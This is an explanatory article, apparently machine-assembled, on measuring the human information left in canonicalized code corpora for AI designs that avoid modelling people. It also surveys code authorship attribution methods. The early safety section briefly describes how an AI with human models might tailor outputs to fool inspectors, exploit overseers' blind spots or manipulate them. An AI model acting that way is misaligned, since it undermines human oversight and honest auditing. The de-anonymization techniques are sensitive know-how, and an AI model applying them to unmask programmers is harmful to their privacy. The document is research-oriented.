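# Measuring residual human information in canonicalized code corpora

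## Why code would be canonicalized, and what the process removes

Canonicalization rewrites programs into a standard form that keeps their behaviour but removes free choices of layout, naming and structure. Compilers, the tools that translate source code into processor instructions, do this routinely because a standard form is easier to optimize. Canonicalization could also be useful in AI safety, where some researchers want no-model-of-humans designs, which are AI systems trained and restricted so that they do not learn to predict or represent people. Such a system would learn from technical material, much of which is code written by people. Canonicalizing the corpus (the body of training material) is a way to remove information about those people. Residual human information is whatever a learner could still infer from the result about people, as individuals or in general.

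### The case for and against AI without human models

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, urged safety researchers to put more work into systems that do not model people. Most safety proposals involve systems that do, because human values are hard to write down and designers instead have the system learn them from what people say, do or approve of.

Kumar and Garrabrant first worry that human models make an AI system's output harder to check. Suppose a system designs a mass transit network for a new city, and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the system has no model of people, a design that looks good is fair evidence of a good design. If it has a model of human approval, the design may look good because the system fitted it to the inspectors. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this using mutual information, the average number of bits that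 one variable provides about another. A human model raises the mutual information between the system's output and the human judgement used to audit it, so the audit is less independent. They compare this to a student preparing for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs that leave a system pursuing the wrong goal. Such a bug seems less dangerous if the goal is solving puzzles than if it concerns human preferences. Their toy example is a flipped sign in front of an otherwise accurate measure of what people want. Knowledge of psychology would also help a faulty system predict which loopholes its overseers will miss, or manipulate them. More speculatively, a detailed simulation of a person might itself matter morally, and a system that predicts agents might develop agent-like parts, though they think this last effect is small.

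Evan Hubinger's 2020 "STEM AI" proposal is an example of such a design. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools (methods for inspecting a model's internal workings) to check that it reasons about nothing else. Hubinger saw a serious drawback in that a model that cannot reason about people cannot help align other AI systems with them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, includes a milder version in its list of ways to reduce risk, which is to narrow a system's knowledge to one domain. Developers already routinely train large models on scientific material for other reasons. The Polymathic AI team, the subject of the Simons Foundation's *Building an AI That Understands the Universe* (2026), builds models for fields from astrophysics to molecular biology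 because its leader, Shirley Ho, doubted that chatbots trained on web text and video were grounded in physical reality.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that these designs also give up human oversight of the system's thinking. People can give a system feedback on its results or its reasoning. Feedback on results can be nearly free of human content, since a physics prediction is right or wrong whoever checks it. Feedback on reasoning carries a lot of information about the people who give it, which the system will learn. A design that excludes this information has to let the system find its own way of reasoning, which may be strange and hard to follow. Shah thinks good oversight could substantially reduce the risk, and he doubts there is a workable approach with very little human modelling. A far more capable system with its own goals might learn about people quickly anyway.

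Garrabrant conceded this drawback, but replied that the two approaches carry different kinds of risk, that far fewer people work on avoiding human models, and that both deserve effort. He also argued that a ban on all thought about people would be easier to police than a ban on manipulation alone. Inspectors might one day be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but it would be much harder to tell whether a system is modeling people to help them or to manipulate them. Shah agreed about the direction of this effect, but still would not have put resources into the approach.

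The reply is reasonable, but it depends on someone being able to check that the system has stayed within the intended limits, and that check has to begin with the training data. Kumar and Garrabrant warned that even tasks that look independent of people reveal a little about their origins. An abstract puzzle, for example, contains information about its designer.

### Why deleting files is not enough

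The simplest way to keep a subject out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. Martin Skladany, in *Here’s How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, proposes a legal ban on training with behavioural economics and neuroscience, so that models don't learn about human weaknesses. Such filtering can work. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, filtering a model's training data brought its score on a test of hazardous biology close to random guessing, without notable damage to unrelated knowledge.

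But hazardous biology is found in particular documents, which a filter can remove. Skladany concedes that an AI system might infer the same human weaknesses from the way people communicate. This problem is acute in code because every file contains human information. Removing the affected files would remove the whole corpus, so the remaining option is to rewrite them.

Even a short source file can contain a lot of information about people. Debian's copy of *gcd.c*, the Linux kernel file that computes the greatest common divisor (the largest number that divides two others), has 85 lines. They include a licence notice, a comment that people often credit the method to Stein although Knuth traced it to a first-century Chinese text, and a remark that the method is faster than division even on processors with decent division hardware. A learner could infer from this that programmers license their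 work, cite authorities, correct each other about who invented a method, and care about speed.

Comments are easy to remove, but other traces of the programmer are harder. In *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code* (2024), Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues sort the clues that identify a programmer into layout (such as indentation), lexical clues (names and other single words and symbols) and syntactic clues (how the programmer builds conditions, loops and expressions). All of these exist because a programming language lets people write the same behaviour in many ways.

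### One function, level by level

The following C function, made up for illustration, also computes the greatest common divisor:

```c
/* Euclid's method, the way we learned it at school */
unsigned hcf( unsigned big, unsigned small )
{
  if (small == 0) return big;
  return hcf( small, big % small );
}
```

The `%` operator gives the remainder of a division. The function calls itself with the second number and the remainder until the remainder is zero. Given 18 and 12, it calls itself with 12 and 6, then with 6 and 0, and returns 6.

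The comment mentions a school. The name `hcf` stands for "highest common factor", a term often used in British and Indian classrooms, so it hints at the author's region. The names `big` and `small` show how the author pictured the two numbers, although the function works in either order. These two names would hardly identify anybody, but they reveal something about how people think, so hiding one author is a different aim from hiding people in general.

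| Level | What disappears | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Formatter | Indentation, spacing, line breaks | Comment, names, all structure |
| Comments deleted, identifiers renamed | The school, `hcf`, `big`, `small` | Number type, recursion, test for zero, order of statements |
| Syntax tree (the program as a nested tree of operations) | Remaining punctuation | Choice of `if` and recursion over a loop |
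| Compiler intermediate code, not optimized | The difference between many kinds of `if`, loop and jump | The function's call to itself, unsigned arithmetic |
| Optimized and stripped machine code | Recursion, function name | Euclid's method by division, unsigned arithmetic, habits of the compiler |

Developers already run formatters every day. Renaming takes more work, and researchers usually combine it with other rules. Horlboge and colleagues wrote 13 of them for C. Their rules number the variables, merge redundant type names, turn `switch` statements into chains of `if`, put braces around every body, and move whatever follows a returning `if` into an `else`. With generic names, the example becomes roughly this:

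```c
unsigned func_0(unsigned var_0, unsigned var_1) {
  if (var_1 == 0) {
    return var_0;
  } else {
    return func_0(var_1, var_0 % var_1);
  }
}
```

Turning this text into a syntax tree removes little more. Converting it to intermediate code, the simplified language in which a compiler does most of its work, is a larger change. It divides the program into blocks, each a short run of instructions that ends in a jump or a return. An old tutorial from LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit, builds a version of the function that subtracts instead of dividing. This version needs five blocks and still calls itself in two places. Names survive only as labels. The tutorial's code gives every intermediate result the name "tmp", and LLVM makes the labels unique.

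Optimization goes further and merges programs that a human reader would consider quite different. In *You can't fool the optimiser*, Matt Godbolt (2025) gives a compiler four odd ways of adding two numbers, including a loop and a recursive function. The compiler reduces all four to the same single instruction. Godbolt explains that it converts different patterns to a canonical form and can then treat them alike.

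The greatest common divisor function is a similar case. Compiled without optimization, it still calls itself, as a listing on the CT Textbook Site shows. With optimization, a loop replaces the call. *Chasing your tail* (Godbolt, 2025) demonstrates this with a function that differs from the example only in its names and comment. The compiled function has twelve instructions, which divide, keep the remainder, test it for zero and repeat. A programmer who had written a loop would have got nearly the same code. LMU's *Example C to Assembly Translations* has such a version, compiled with an old release of GCC, another common compiler. The six instructions of its inner loop match, one for one, those that a recent GCC produces from the recursive function.

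The LMU listing also contains the file name, the function name and a line identifying the compiler. Stripping, which deletes names and other labels that the processor does not need, removes most such information.

Some choices survive all of this. Declaring the numbers as `unsigned` instead of `int` produces a different division instruction. The choice of algorithm also survives. The Linux kernel's version works by shifting and subtracting, and an ordinary compiler will not turn it into Euclid's division. Compilation can also add a trace. Godbolt reported in *Missed optimizations in classic "gcd" implementation* that GCC 15.2.1 produces fifteen instructions, some of them redundant, where Clang 21 produces twelve. If different people compiled the programs in a collection, the machine code therefore reflects their choice of tools. A corpus builder can avoid this by compiling everything with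 one compiler and one set of options.

Canonicalization leaves much more human information in a full program than in a five-line function. Horlboge and colleagues found that their rules left behind text strings, the list of included libraries, the calls to those libraries and the general organization of the program. An error message written in English or Portuguese stays in that language after compilation, and researchers have traced even compiled programs to their authors. No canonicalizer can bring all programs with the same behaviour to one form, because it could then be used to decide whether any two programs are equivalent, which no algorithm can do in general.

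### Classifiers, probes and chance

Most attempts to measure what is left use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, called training data, to sort items into classes. In authorship work, the items are pieces of code and the classes are programmers. Researchers score the classifier on test data it has not seen, because it can do well on its training data by memorizing them. Horlboge and colleagues, for instance, took code by 30 contestants who had all solved the same eight programming tasks. They trained the classifier on seven tasks and tested it on the eighth, so it could not succeed by recognizing a solution from its training data.

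A classifier's accuracy should be compared with the chance level, the accuracy that guessing would achieve. This is about 3% for 30 equally likely authors and about 1% for the 81 developers in the same researchers' second collection. The chance level is higher when the classes are unequal. If nine in ten programs come from one group, a classifier that always names that group scores 90% without learning anything about the code. On the 30 contestants, the better of two classifiers named the right author 75% of the time, after the researchers had removed comments and made the layout more uniform. The first level of canonicalization, even with comments removed, therefore leaves plenty of information for a classifier to use.

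A probe is also a classifier, usually a small one, but its input is another model's activations, the long lists of numbers a neural network computes as it processes a program. Researchers train the probe on those numbers alone to find out what information they contain. If a model were trained only on renamed code and a probe could still tell from its activations which functions were originally named `hcf` and which `gcd`, some correlate of the author's schooling would have survived the renaming.

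A human reader sees no sign of a particular author in the twelve instructions at the end of the process. This is weak evidence that the human information is gone, because classifiers pick up regularities that people overlook, so confirming its removal requires another test.

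## Hiding one author and hiding people in general

Anyone testing a canonicalized corpus first has to decide what to test for, because a corpus can reveal who wrote a program, which group the author belongs to, and what people in general are like. A no-model-of-humans design depends on hiding the last of these, which a corpus can still reveal even when it hides every author perfectly.

### Three quantities

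Let X be a program picked at random from the corpus and A its author. I(A;X), the mutual information between them, is the average number of bits that a program reveals about who wrote it. If it is zero, the corpus provides individual anonymity, meaning that nobody can tie a program to its author. Naming one person out of N takes at most log₂ N bits, and a program cannot reveal more about its author's identity than that:

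I(A;X) ≤ log₂ N

The limit is 6.3 bits for the 81 developers in Horlboge and colleagues' second collection, about 20 bits for a million programmers, and about 33 bits for everyone alive.

Let G be the author's group, such as a region or a level of skill. I(G;X) is the average number of bits that a program reveals about the group. The author determines the group, so I(G;X) cannot exceed I(A;X). Perfect anonymity therefore hides the group too, but near-perfect anonymity may not. Suppose a corpus has 80 authors, 40 from India and 40 from Brazil, and each program reveals its author's country and nothing else. The best possible guess at the author is right 2.5% of the time, against 1.25% by chance. An authorship test would detect almost nothing, yet a trait predictor (a classifier for a property that many authors share) could identify the country every time.

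Finally, let D be the whole corpus and H the facts about people, treated as answers to a long list of questions, such as whether people sleep at night, whether they work in weekly cycles and what mistakes they make when they count. A learner that starts without the answers gains, on average, I(H;D) bits about them from the corpus. This is aggregate human modelling, which means learning how people in general think, make mistakes, name and organise things, or live, without identifying anyone.

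The number of authors does not limit I(H;D). A learner that starts with even odds on each of a thousand independent yes-or-no questions about people, and can answer them all from the corpus, gains a thousand bits whether the corpus has one author or a million. I(H;D) is limited only by how much there is to know about people and how much data the corpus holds. Adding files can raise I(H;D) but never lower it.

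Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about bugs in *Thoughts on Human Models* concerns the mutual information between a system's knowledge and human preferences, which is closely related to I(H;D). A system that learns only from D cannot know more about people than D contains, so a low I(H;D) would keep that mutual information low too. Nobody can calculate I(H;D) directly, because that would require a probability for every way people might have turned out. Researchers can only test whether a learner can answer particular questions about people.

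### Two corpora at opposite extremes

If one person wrote all 10,000 programs in a corpus, a program reveals nothing about which of the corpus's authors wrote it, because there is only one possible author and log₂ 1 is zero. This zero applies only to the corpus taken alone, since somebody with outside samples of the person's code might still recognise it. The programs can still reveal things about people in general. If they include payroll software, a school timetable, a dating site and a pill reminder, a learner could find out from them that people work for money, teach their children in groups, look for partners and forget their medicine.

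Suppose 1,024 people are each randomly assigned a different number, and each presses a button ten times. At every press, a machine generates a file of random arithmetic that includes the person's number as a constant. A classifier could learn to identify the person behind every file, so I(A;X) takes its maximum value of 10 bits. The corpus still contains no information about people in general, because neither the arithmetic nor the numbers depend on anything about them.

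An authorship score cannot replace a measurement of aggregate human information. The two often fall together in real corpora, because deleting comments and names removes clues of both kinds. They differ most clearly for habits that everyone shares. If every programmer in a corpus calls the loop counter `i`, an authorship classifier will learn to ignore the name because it doesn't help tell them apart, but the name is still information about how people name things.

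A canonicalizer can make a human habit more prominent. Suppose it renames all loop counters to `i` because most programmers prefer that name. This removes a clue that could help identify programmers who chose another name, but it also writes the majority's preference into every file. An arbitrary label such as `var_0` hides individual authors equally well without recording that preference.

### Why differential privacy is the wrong guarantee

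Differential privacy is the best-known mathematical guarantee for data about people, and it may look like a natural standard for a canonicalized corpus. Dwork and Roth, in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014), set out the theory. The guarantee applies to a randomized procedure M, which might publish a statistic or train a model. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible results. M is differentially private with parameter ε if

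P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, replacing all of one programmer's files with something else raises the probability of any result by at most about 11%. Someone who sees the result can therefore tell very little about that programmer's files.

Differential privacy allows analysts to learn about a population as a whole, as its inventors intended. Dwork and Smith, in *Differential Privacy for Statistics*, recall that their main motivating case in 2002 was a body like the US Census Bureau, which collects sensitive answers to publish facts about the population. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a talk on guidance for the US standards agency NIST, Near, Darais and colleagues give a description of privacy-preserving analysis that includes providing useful information about the population.

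In a standard example, a medical study finds that smoking and lung cancer are correlated, and an insurer who knows that Alice smokes raises her premium. The study has cost her money, but its finding would have been the same without her data. The keynote slides *Differential Privacy and Data Analysis* call the link between smoking and cancer "exactly the sort of information we want to be able to learn". The designer of a system without human models, by contrast, wants to keep the system from learning facts about smokers in general, and cares little whether Alice took part in the study.

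Suppose an analyst wants to publish the share of 100,000 programmers who call their loop counter `i`. One programmer can change this share by at most 1/100,000. A common method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, with an average size of 1/100,000 divided by ε. For ε = 0.1, the average size is 0.01 percentage points, so the published share is almost exact even though each programmer has strong protection.

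The definition also limits how many bits the result can reveal. At ε = 0.1, the result reveals at most 0.14 bits about one programmer's files, even to somebody who has seen everyone else's. For all 100,000 programmers, the limit is about 14,000 bits, and any of those bits may be about people in general.

A much smaller ε would close this gap, but at ε = 0.00001 the limit for the whole group falls to 1.4 bits, so the model would learn practically nothing about people or programming. The definition depends on whose data a fact came from and not on what the fact is about, so it provides no way to hide the working week while letting the model learn a sorting algorithm.

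Ordinary canonicalizers are not differentially private. They are deterministic, so if changing one person's files changes the output at all, no finite ε satisfies the definition. A company could protect its contributors by applying differential privacy later, when it trains a model on the rewritten code. That would be a sensible protection, but it would not prevent the system from modeling people.

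### Human facts in what programs do

Names and comments are the obvious places to look for human information, but a good deal of it lies in a program's behaviour. The following function, again made up for illustration, has already gone through renaming:

```c
unsigned func_0(unsigned var_0, unsigned var_1) {
  if (var_0 <= 40) {
    return var_0 * var_1;
  } else {
    return 40 * var_1 + (var_0 - 40) * var_1 * 3 / 2;
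  }
}
```

It calculates a week's pay from hours worked and an hourly rate. It multiplies the first 40 hours by that rate and any further hours by 1.5 times the rate. Someone who works 45 hours at 20 dollars an hour gets 800 dollars for the first 40 hours and 150 for the other five, 950 in total.

An optimizing compiler will change how this code looks. It may test for "less than 41" instead of "at most 40", build the multiplication by 40 out of shifts and additions, and halve a number by shifting its bits one place. The machine code must still return 950 for inputs of 45 and 20 and apply a different rule above 40. A learner that traces the code, or runs it on enough inputs, can recover the length of a standard working week and the overtime premium.

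Calendar code is similar. A function that finds the day of the week repeats its answers every seven days. The compiler may replace the division by 7 with a multiplication by a large constant, but it cannot alter the cycle. A table of month lengths still begins 31, 28, 31, 30, and the leap-year rule still tests whether the year is divisible by 4, 100 and 400. The leap-year rule reflects astronomy, since it keeps the calendar in step with the Earth's orbit, but the seven-day week and the short February are human conventions.

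Branches and strings also carry information about people. A branch that holds a reminder program's messages until eight in the morning reflects when people sleep. The payroll program has to keep the strings "Overtime" and "Parental leave" because it prints them on the payslip.

No canonicalizer can avoid this. Let B(D) stand for the behaviour of all the programs in the corpus, and c(D) for the corpus after canonicalization. The behaviour is the same before and after, and it can be worked out from the rewritten code, so

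I(H;c(D)) ≥ I(H;B(D))

Better rewriting rules cannot remove what the programs' behaviour reveals about people. To reduce that information, a developer would have to change what the programs do, perhaps by replacing 40 with a random number, or leave some programs out of the corpus.

Payroll and calendar software would be easy to leave out, but it is harder to know where to stop, because much technical code is designed around the human body. Music software often handles 44,100 sound samples per second, a rate that covers the range of human hearing. Video compression throws away fine colour detail because the eye is less sensitive to it than to brightness. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant make a similar point about designing a transit network, a task that is hard even to specify without modelling the people who will use it.

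How much a particular learner would infer from this is less certain. A system with no prior information about people could infer little from one payroll function, whose graph is a line with a bend at 40. But a large corpus would contain the same few numbers (7, 12, 24, 40, 52, 60) in thousands of otherwise unrelated programs, often next to strings that explain them.

### The naturalness of software

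Human information also lies in how programmers choose to express a given behaviour. *NatGen* (2022), which introduces a way of training models on code, distinguishes two channels. Compilers and other tools use the formal channel, which determines what a program does. People rely on the natural channel, which includes names and comments. Canonicalization preserves the formal channel and tries to remove the information in the natural one.

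The natural channel has strong statistical regularities. In *On the Naturalness of Software* (2012), Hindle, Barr and colleagues proposed that people write programs much as they speak. Programming languages permit great complexity, but people mostly write simple, repetitive code. The researchers tested this with n-gram models, which predict each token (a word or symbol) from the few tokens before it. For example, a model trained on enough loops would predict `;i++) {` after `for (i=0;i<10`, as a programmer would.

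The later journal version of *On the Naturalness of Software* scored language models by cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. A score of 8 bits is equivalent to choosing among 256 equally likely tokens, and 2 bits to choosing among four. English scored just under 8 bits and some Java projects scored under 2, after the researchers had removed all comments from the code.

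Java's simple grammar cannot fully explain this result, because each Java project was easier to predict from its own code than from another project's. The researchers found this by training a model on each of ten projects and testing it on the other nine. They also compared ten kinds of application for Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Cross-entropy was 3 to 4.5 bits within one kind and typically 5 to 5.5 bits between kinds. Part of the regularity therefore comes from teams and fields of work.

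Later researchers disagreed about how much grammar contributes. Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019), in *Natural Software Revisited*, found that code without its syntax tokens was only slightly more predictable than English. In an earlier version of the work, *Analyzing the Predictability of Source Code* (Rahman, 2018), brackets, semicolons, keywords and operators made up 59% of Java tokens. English needed 2.9 times as many bits per token as Java, but the ratio fell to about 1.5 when these tokens were removed, and to 1.2 for the English that programmers write on the question site Stack Overflow.

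Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, concluded instead that people choose to write code repetitively, perhaps because it is hard to read and write. They also removed syntax from code, and removed words such as prepositions and pronouns from English, and the gap between the two grew. When they instead gave their models the full grammatical structure of both languages, Java was still more predictable than English. English by language learners, lawyers and technical writers showed similar repetition, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. In a later paper, Casalnuovo and other colleagues attributed the disagreement with Rahman's group to different ways of removing syntax. Both groups found some repetition that syntax does not explain, but they disagree about how much.

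Rahman also compared sequences of tokens with small graphs of how a program's operations depend on one another. The graphs were more repetitive, and the most common fifth accounted for about 81% of all uses. Converting code from text to a more abstract form may therefore make shared habits easier to find.

A more direct test of human choice holds the meaning of the code constant. Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?*, observe that most people would write `i = i+1` and few would write `i = 1+i`, although a computer treats them alike. They trained language models on some Java projects, then rewrote expressions from others without changing what the code did. On average, a model assigned the original order of a sum or product 1.68 times the probability of the swapped order. For a model that also tracked local style, the ratio was about eight.

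Renaming did not remove these preferences. The researchers replaced names and most literal values (numbers and strings written into the code) with generic labels, then turned comparisons such as `a <= b` into `b >= a`. The models still assigned the original more than three times the probability of the changed version. Removing unnecessary parentheses, however, made no significant difference to the basic model. The researchers also showed pairs of snippets to 60 people who had passed a short Java test. In 62% of cases, they preferred the version that the model rated more probable. This supports the idea that the statistics partly reflect human taste, though the agreement was well short of complete.

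A canonicalizer can remove such preferences by putting operands in a fixed order, as compilers often do. It needs a rule for each shared habit, including those nobody has thought to list. An authorship test will not help find the unlisted ones, because a preference common to all programmers does not distinguish one from another.

However, predictability does not itself measure human information. Random symbols are as unpredictable as possible but contain no information about people. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared human functions in Python, Java and C with versions that AI models had written from the same descriptions. They replaced every name and literal with a label for its role, such as "parameter" or "variable". This reduced the unpredictability of the human Python from about 5 bits per token to 0.95, so most of it had been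 in the names and literals. The three AI models' Python scored between 0.75 and 0.82, and human code was the least predictable in all three languages.

Human code is thus more regular than English and less regular than the output of these models, which are small or old by current standards. Low cross-entropy cannot show that a person wrote the code. It also cannot show that the code is free of human influence, because the models learned their regular style largely from code that people wrote.

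Mistakes have a statistical pattern too. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) reports that, across thousands of bug fixes from ten Java projects, faulty code tended to be less predictable to a language model than ordinary code. A model trained on enough examples could learn where programmers tend to make mistakes, such as running a loop one time too many. Renaming and reordering won't remove the extra pass, which a canonicalizer has to keep because it is part of what the program does.

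## How an authorship classifier tests a code corpus

An authorship classifier learns to match programs to their authors. A researcher can use one to test a canonicalized corpus by taking some programs whose authors are known and canonicalizing them like the rest. The score depends heavily on which programs the researcher picks and which of them go into the test set. A careless choice lets the classifier score well without recognising anyone's style.

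### From source files to a score

Much later work builds on *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015), which used C++ programs from Google Code Jam, an annual contest with public entries by named authors. In an ordinary project, a classifier could tell programmers apart by what their code does, for example if one writes the user interface and another the network code. Contestants solve the same tasks, so the classifier has to rely more on how they write. The main dataset came from 250 contestants from 2014 who had all solved the same nine tasks, in files of about 70 lines.

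The researchers turned each file into a list of numbers, called features. Layout features include the share of white space and whether opening braces usually sit on their own line. Lexical features include a count of every word and measures such as average line length. Syntactic features come from the syntax tree, and the most useful ones count pairs of neighbouring nodes. The `hcf` function shown earlier has its opening brace on a separate line and uses the word `small` four times. Its tree has pairs such as a `return` directly under an `if`, and a function call directly under a `return`. Renaming changes the word counts but not these pairs.

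For 250 authors, this produced about 120,000 features, most of them useless. The researchers kept those with a positive information gain, which is the mutual information between a single feature and the author:

IG(A, Mᵢ) = H(A) − H(A | Mᵢ)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the author in bits, and H(A | Mᵢ) is the uncertainty that remains after learning the value of feature i. With 250 equally likely authors, H(A) is about 8 bits. A yes-or-no feature can remove at most one bit, so a classifier must combine at least eight of them to identify an author. The researchers identified 928 important features, of which 44% were syntactic, 1% described layout and the rest were lexical.

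They then trained a random forest of 300 decision trees. Each tree is a series of tests on features (such as whether the file contains `small` more than twice) that ends in an author's name. Training grows each tree from a different random sample of files and considers only a few random features at each branch, so that the trees make different mistakes. The forest's prediction is the author named by the most trees.

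The researchers trained the forest on eight tasks, tested it on the ninth, and repeated this until every task had served as the test. It named the right author 95% of the time, compared with 0.4% for random guessing. Choosing features on the same data that supply the test files can inflate accuracy, so the researchers also used the features chosen on the 2014 data to classify code by 250 contestants from 2012. Accuracy was 97%.

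Their best-known accuracy figures are 98% for 250 contestants and 94% for 1,600 (92.83% in the body of the paper). Both groups came from several years of the contest, and the researchers acknowledge that the classifier may therefore partly recognise the tasks. The 95% to 97% accuracy on shared tasks is thus a better measure of style.

In another comparison, on code from 62 contestants, the classifier's accuracy was 98% with all features, 96% with syntactic features alone and 89% without them. This suggests that canonicalizing code with a formatter and a renaming tool would leave most of the authorship signal in place. However, the syntactic features also count the words at the leaves of the syntax tree, which include names, so the 96% does not measure accuracy on renamed code.

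In 2018, Abuhamad, AbuHmed and colleagues, in *Large-Scale and Language-Oblivious Code Authorship Identification*, replaced the hand-designed features with learned ones. Their system does not parse the program. It gives each word or pair of words in a file a weight called TF-IDF, which is the term's frequency in that file multiplied by

log(|D| / DF) + 1

where |D| is the number of files and DF the number that contain the term. Rare terms therefore count for more. A recurrent neural network, a type that processes its input in steps, condenses the weights into a shorter list of numbers, and a random forest names the author. Accuracy was 96% for 1,600 contestants and 92.3% for 8,903. In the large tests, the most useful terms were mostly keywords of the programming language, which renaming does not touch.

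Both methods did somewhat worse when other researchers ran them. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports 90.5% for the older method and 85% for the neural one on 204 contestants from 2017.

### What inflates the scores

To save time, many contestants paste the same opening block into every entry. It lists libraries, defines a few abbreviations and includes a routine for reading the input. Abuhamad and colleagues show the top thirty terms for five programmers, and twelve of them come from lines that include libraries or define macros (abbreviations that the compiler expands). One is `define pb`, part of a common contest shorthand for adding an item to a list. Holding out a whole task from training does not remove this clue to authorship, because the programmer's entry for that task contains the same block.

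Contest datasets also favour skilled programmers, who are easier to identify. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues identified contestants who had solved 14 tasks 96% of the time from the seven easier ones, and contestants who had solved only seven 91% of the time. A dataset limited to people who solved at least nine tasks leaves out the weakest contestants.

In a 2019 University of Waterloo thesis, *Source Code Stylometry and Authorship Attribution for Open Source*, Watson tried to replicate the 2015 result with nine files from each of 250 contestants. The F1 score was 0.71 (0.74 in the body of the thesis), compared with 0.98 in the original. Averaged over all files, as it is here, F1 equals accuracy, the share of files attributed to the correct author.

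Watson calls the conditions identical, but the replication's parser ignored everything below the level of whole statements, and its training sets were slightly smaller. With all the files by the 250 most prolific contestants, F1 rose to 0.88. The replication is therefore weak evidence against the original figure, especially since Choi and colleagues came much closer to it. It does show how much a score depends on the details of the features and the amount of code per author.

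A more serious problem is that a classifier may recognise the subject of a program instead of its author's style. Watson illustrates this with novels. A classifier that only counts words could tell a chapter by H. G. Wells from one by Agatha Christie, because Wells mostly wrote science fiction and Christie mostly mysteries. The same classifier would probably attribute a novel by Isaac Asimov to Wells.

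Datasets from GitHub, a large host of open-source projects, often let a classifier identify authors by their projects rather than their style. To be sure who wrote what, researchers collect projects with a single programmer, then train on some files from each project and test on others. Each author's files therefore tend to share a subject, a set of libraries and a vocabulary. Bogomolov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2020), in *Authorship Attribution of Source Code*, call such influences the "work context", which also includes the team and its coding conventions. Their model, which uses paths through the syntax tree, distinguished 40 Java programmers with 98% accuracy on a dataset of this kind. On data closer to ordinary software development, accuracy fell to 22% for 21 developers, where guessing would give about 5%. They point to work context and changes in programmers' habits over time as reasons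 for the drop.

The safest split holds out whole projects. Watson first tested individual functions within 37 projects, each with between 3 and 37 authors, and the classifier was right about 75% of the time. Watson then trained it on the contributors' other work and tested it on three projects that were absent from the training data:

| Project | Candidates | Accuracy | Equal guessing | Always naming the most frequent author |
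|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 6 | 35% | 17% | 39% |
| Ethereum | 5 | 22% | 20% | 61% |
| TrinityCore (a game engine) | 7 | 21% | 14% | 38% |

The last column is calculated from the number of test functions by each author. The classifier fell short of this standard in all three cases, though the standard is harsh because the training data do not show who wrote most of an unseen project. In the Ethereum test, it attributed about three quarters of the functions to one contributor, who had supplied 56% of the training examples. The contributor it recognised best in Bitcoin often worked on the graphical interface, so subject matter probably helped even here.

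Watson concludes that the task largely dictates a program's structure, so any concise description of style that works for one kind of software will fail for most others. Three projects are too few to establish this, particularly when one candidate's training data contained only 36 functions. Identification also gets easier when the classifier has more code by the same person to judge. Watson summarises a 2018 experiment by Dauber and colleagues in which a classifier identified the author of a single code fragment, out of 104 programmers, about half the time. With about 30 fragments by the same person, it was right about 90% of the time. Authors are therefore easier to identify in a corpus that keeps each author's files together than a test on single files would suggest.

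### Language models and unknown authors

Language models trained on code have raised the scores, including on difficult data. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) fine-tuned seven such models, training them further on code labeled with its author. The best model scored 100% on 160 contest files by 20 authors and 96% on code by 66 C programmers from GitHub. The GitHub test used ordinary cross-validation, which can put files from the same project in both the training and test sets, so similar subject matter may have contributed to the score.

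Their hardest dataset came from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and contained mostly short solutions by 198 authors. The best model identified the author correctly 74% of the time, compared with 32% for Bogomolov and colleagues' neural network and 4% for always guessing the most prolific author. Errors were common on short programs and on exercises that nearly everyone solves the same way. Even so, accuracy was 50% on snippets of at most 50 tokens, roughly the length of `hcf`, and 82% on snippets of 501 to 1,000 tokens.

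Programming language is a confound in the LeetCode data. Only four of the 198 programmers wrote any C#, so the language alone narrowed the candidates for a C# program to four. This could help explain why the best model scored 95% on C# programs and 72% on C++ programs. The researchers attribute the gap to the greater similarity of the C++ solutions.

All these tests assume that the true author is among the candidates, which is unlikely for a program from a large public corpus. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues therefore rejected any attribution that received less than 15% of the trees' votes. In a trial with 30 known contestants, this rule rejected all 420 files by outsiders. It also rejected six of 150 files by the known contestants, including four that the forest had attributed correctly.

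Choi and colleagues asked general-purpose language models, without training them for the task, which of a few suspects wrote a program, or whether none did. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was right up to 88.5% of the time with three suspects and up to 83.5% with ten. Always answering "none" would have scored 50%. For 500 GitHub authors, the researchers ran a knockout tournament in which a model picked the author whose code was most similar from each group of up to 12. With one sample per author, this found the right person about 65% of the time, against 0.2% by chance. Every project had a single contributor, so a shared subject may again have helped.

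Verification means deciding whether two programs have the same author. It needs no list of candidate authors, so it suits a corpus whose authors are mostly unknown. On 100 pairs of programs by the same contestant and 100 by different ones, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o both scored about 89%, where chance is 50%. The models may have seen these contest entries in training, which could have raised their scores. But averaged across the same prompts, OpenAI's earlier GPT-3.5 scored 54% and GPT-4o scored 87%. Today's models are several generations newer, so these figures may well understate what is now possible.

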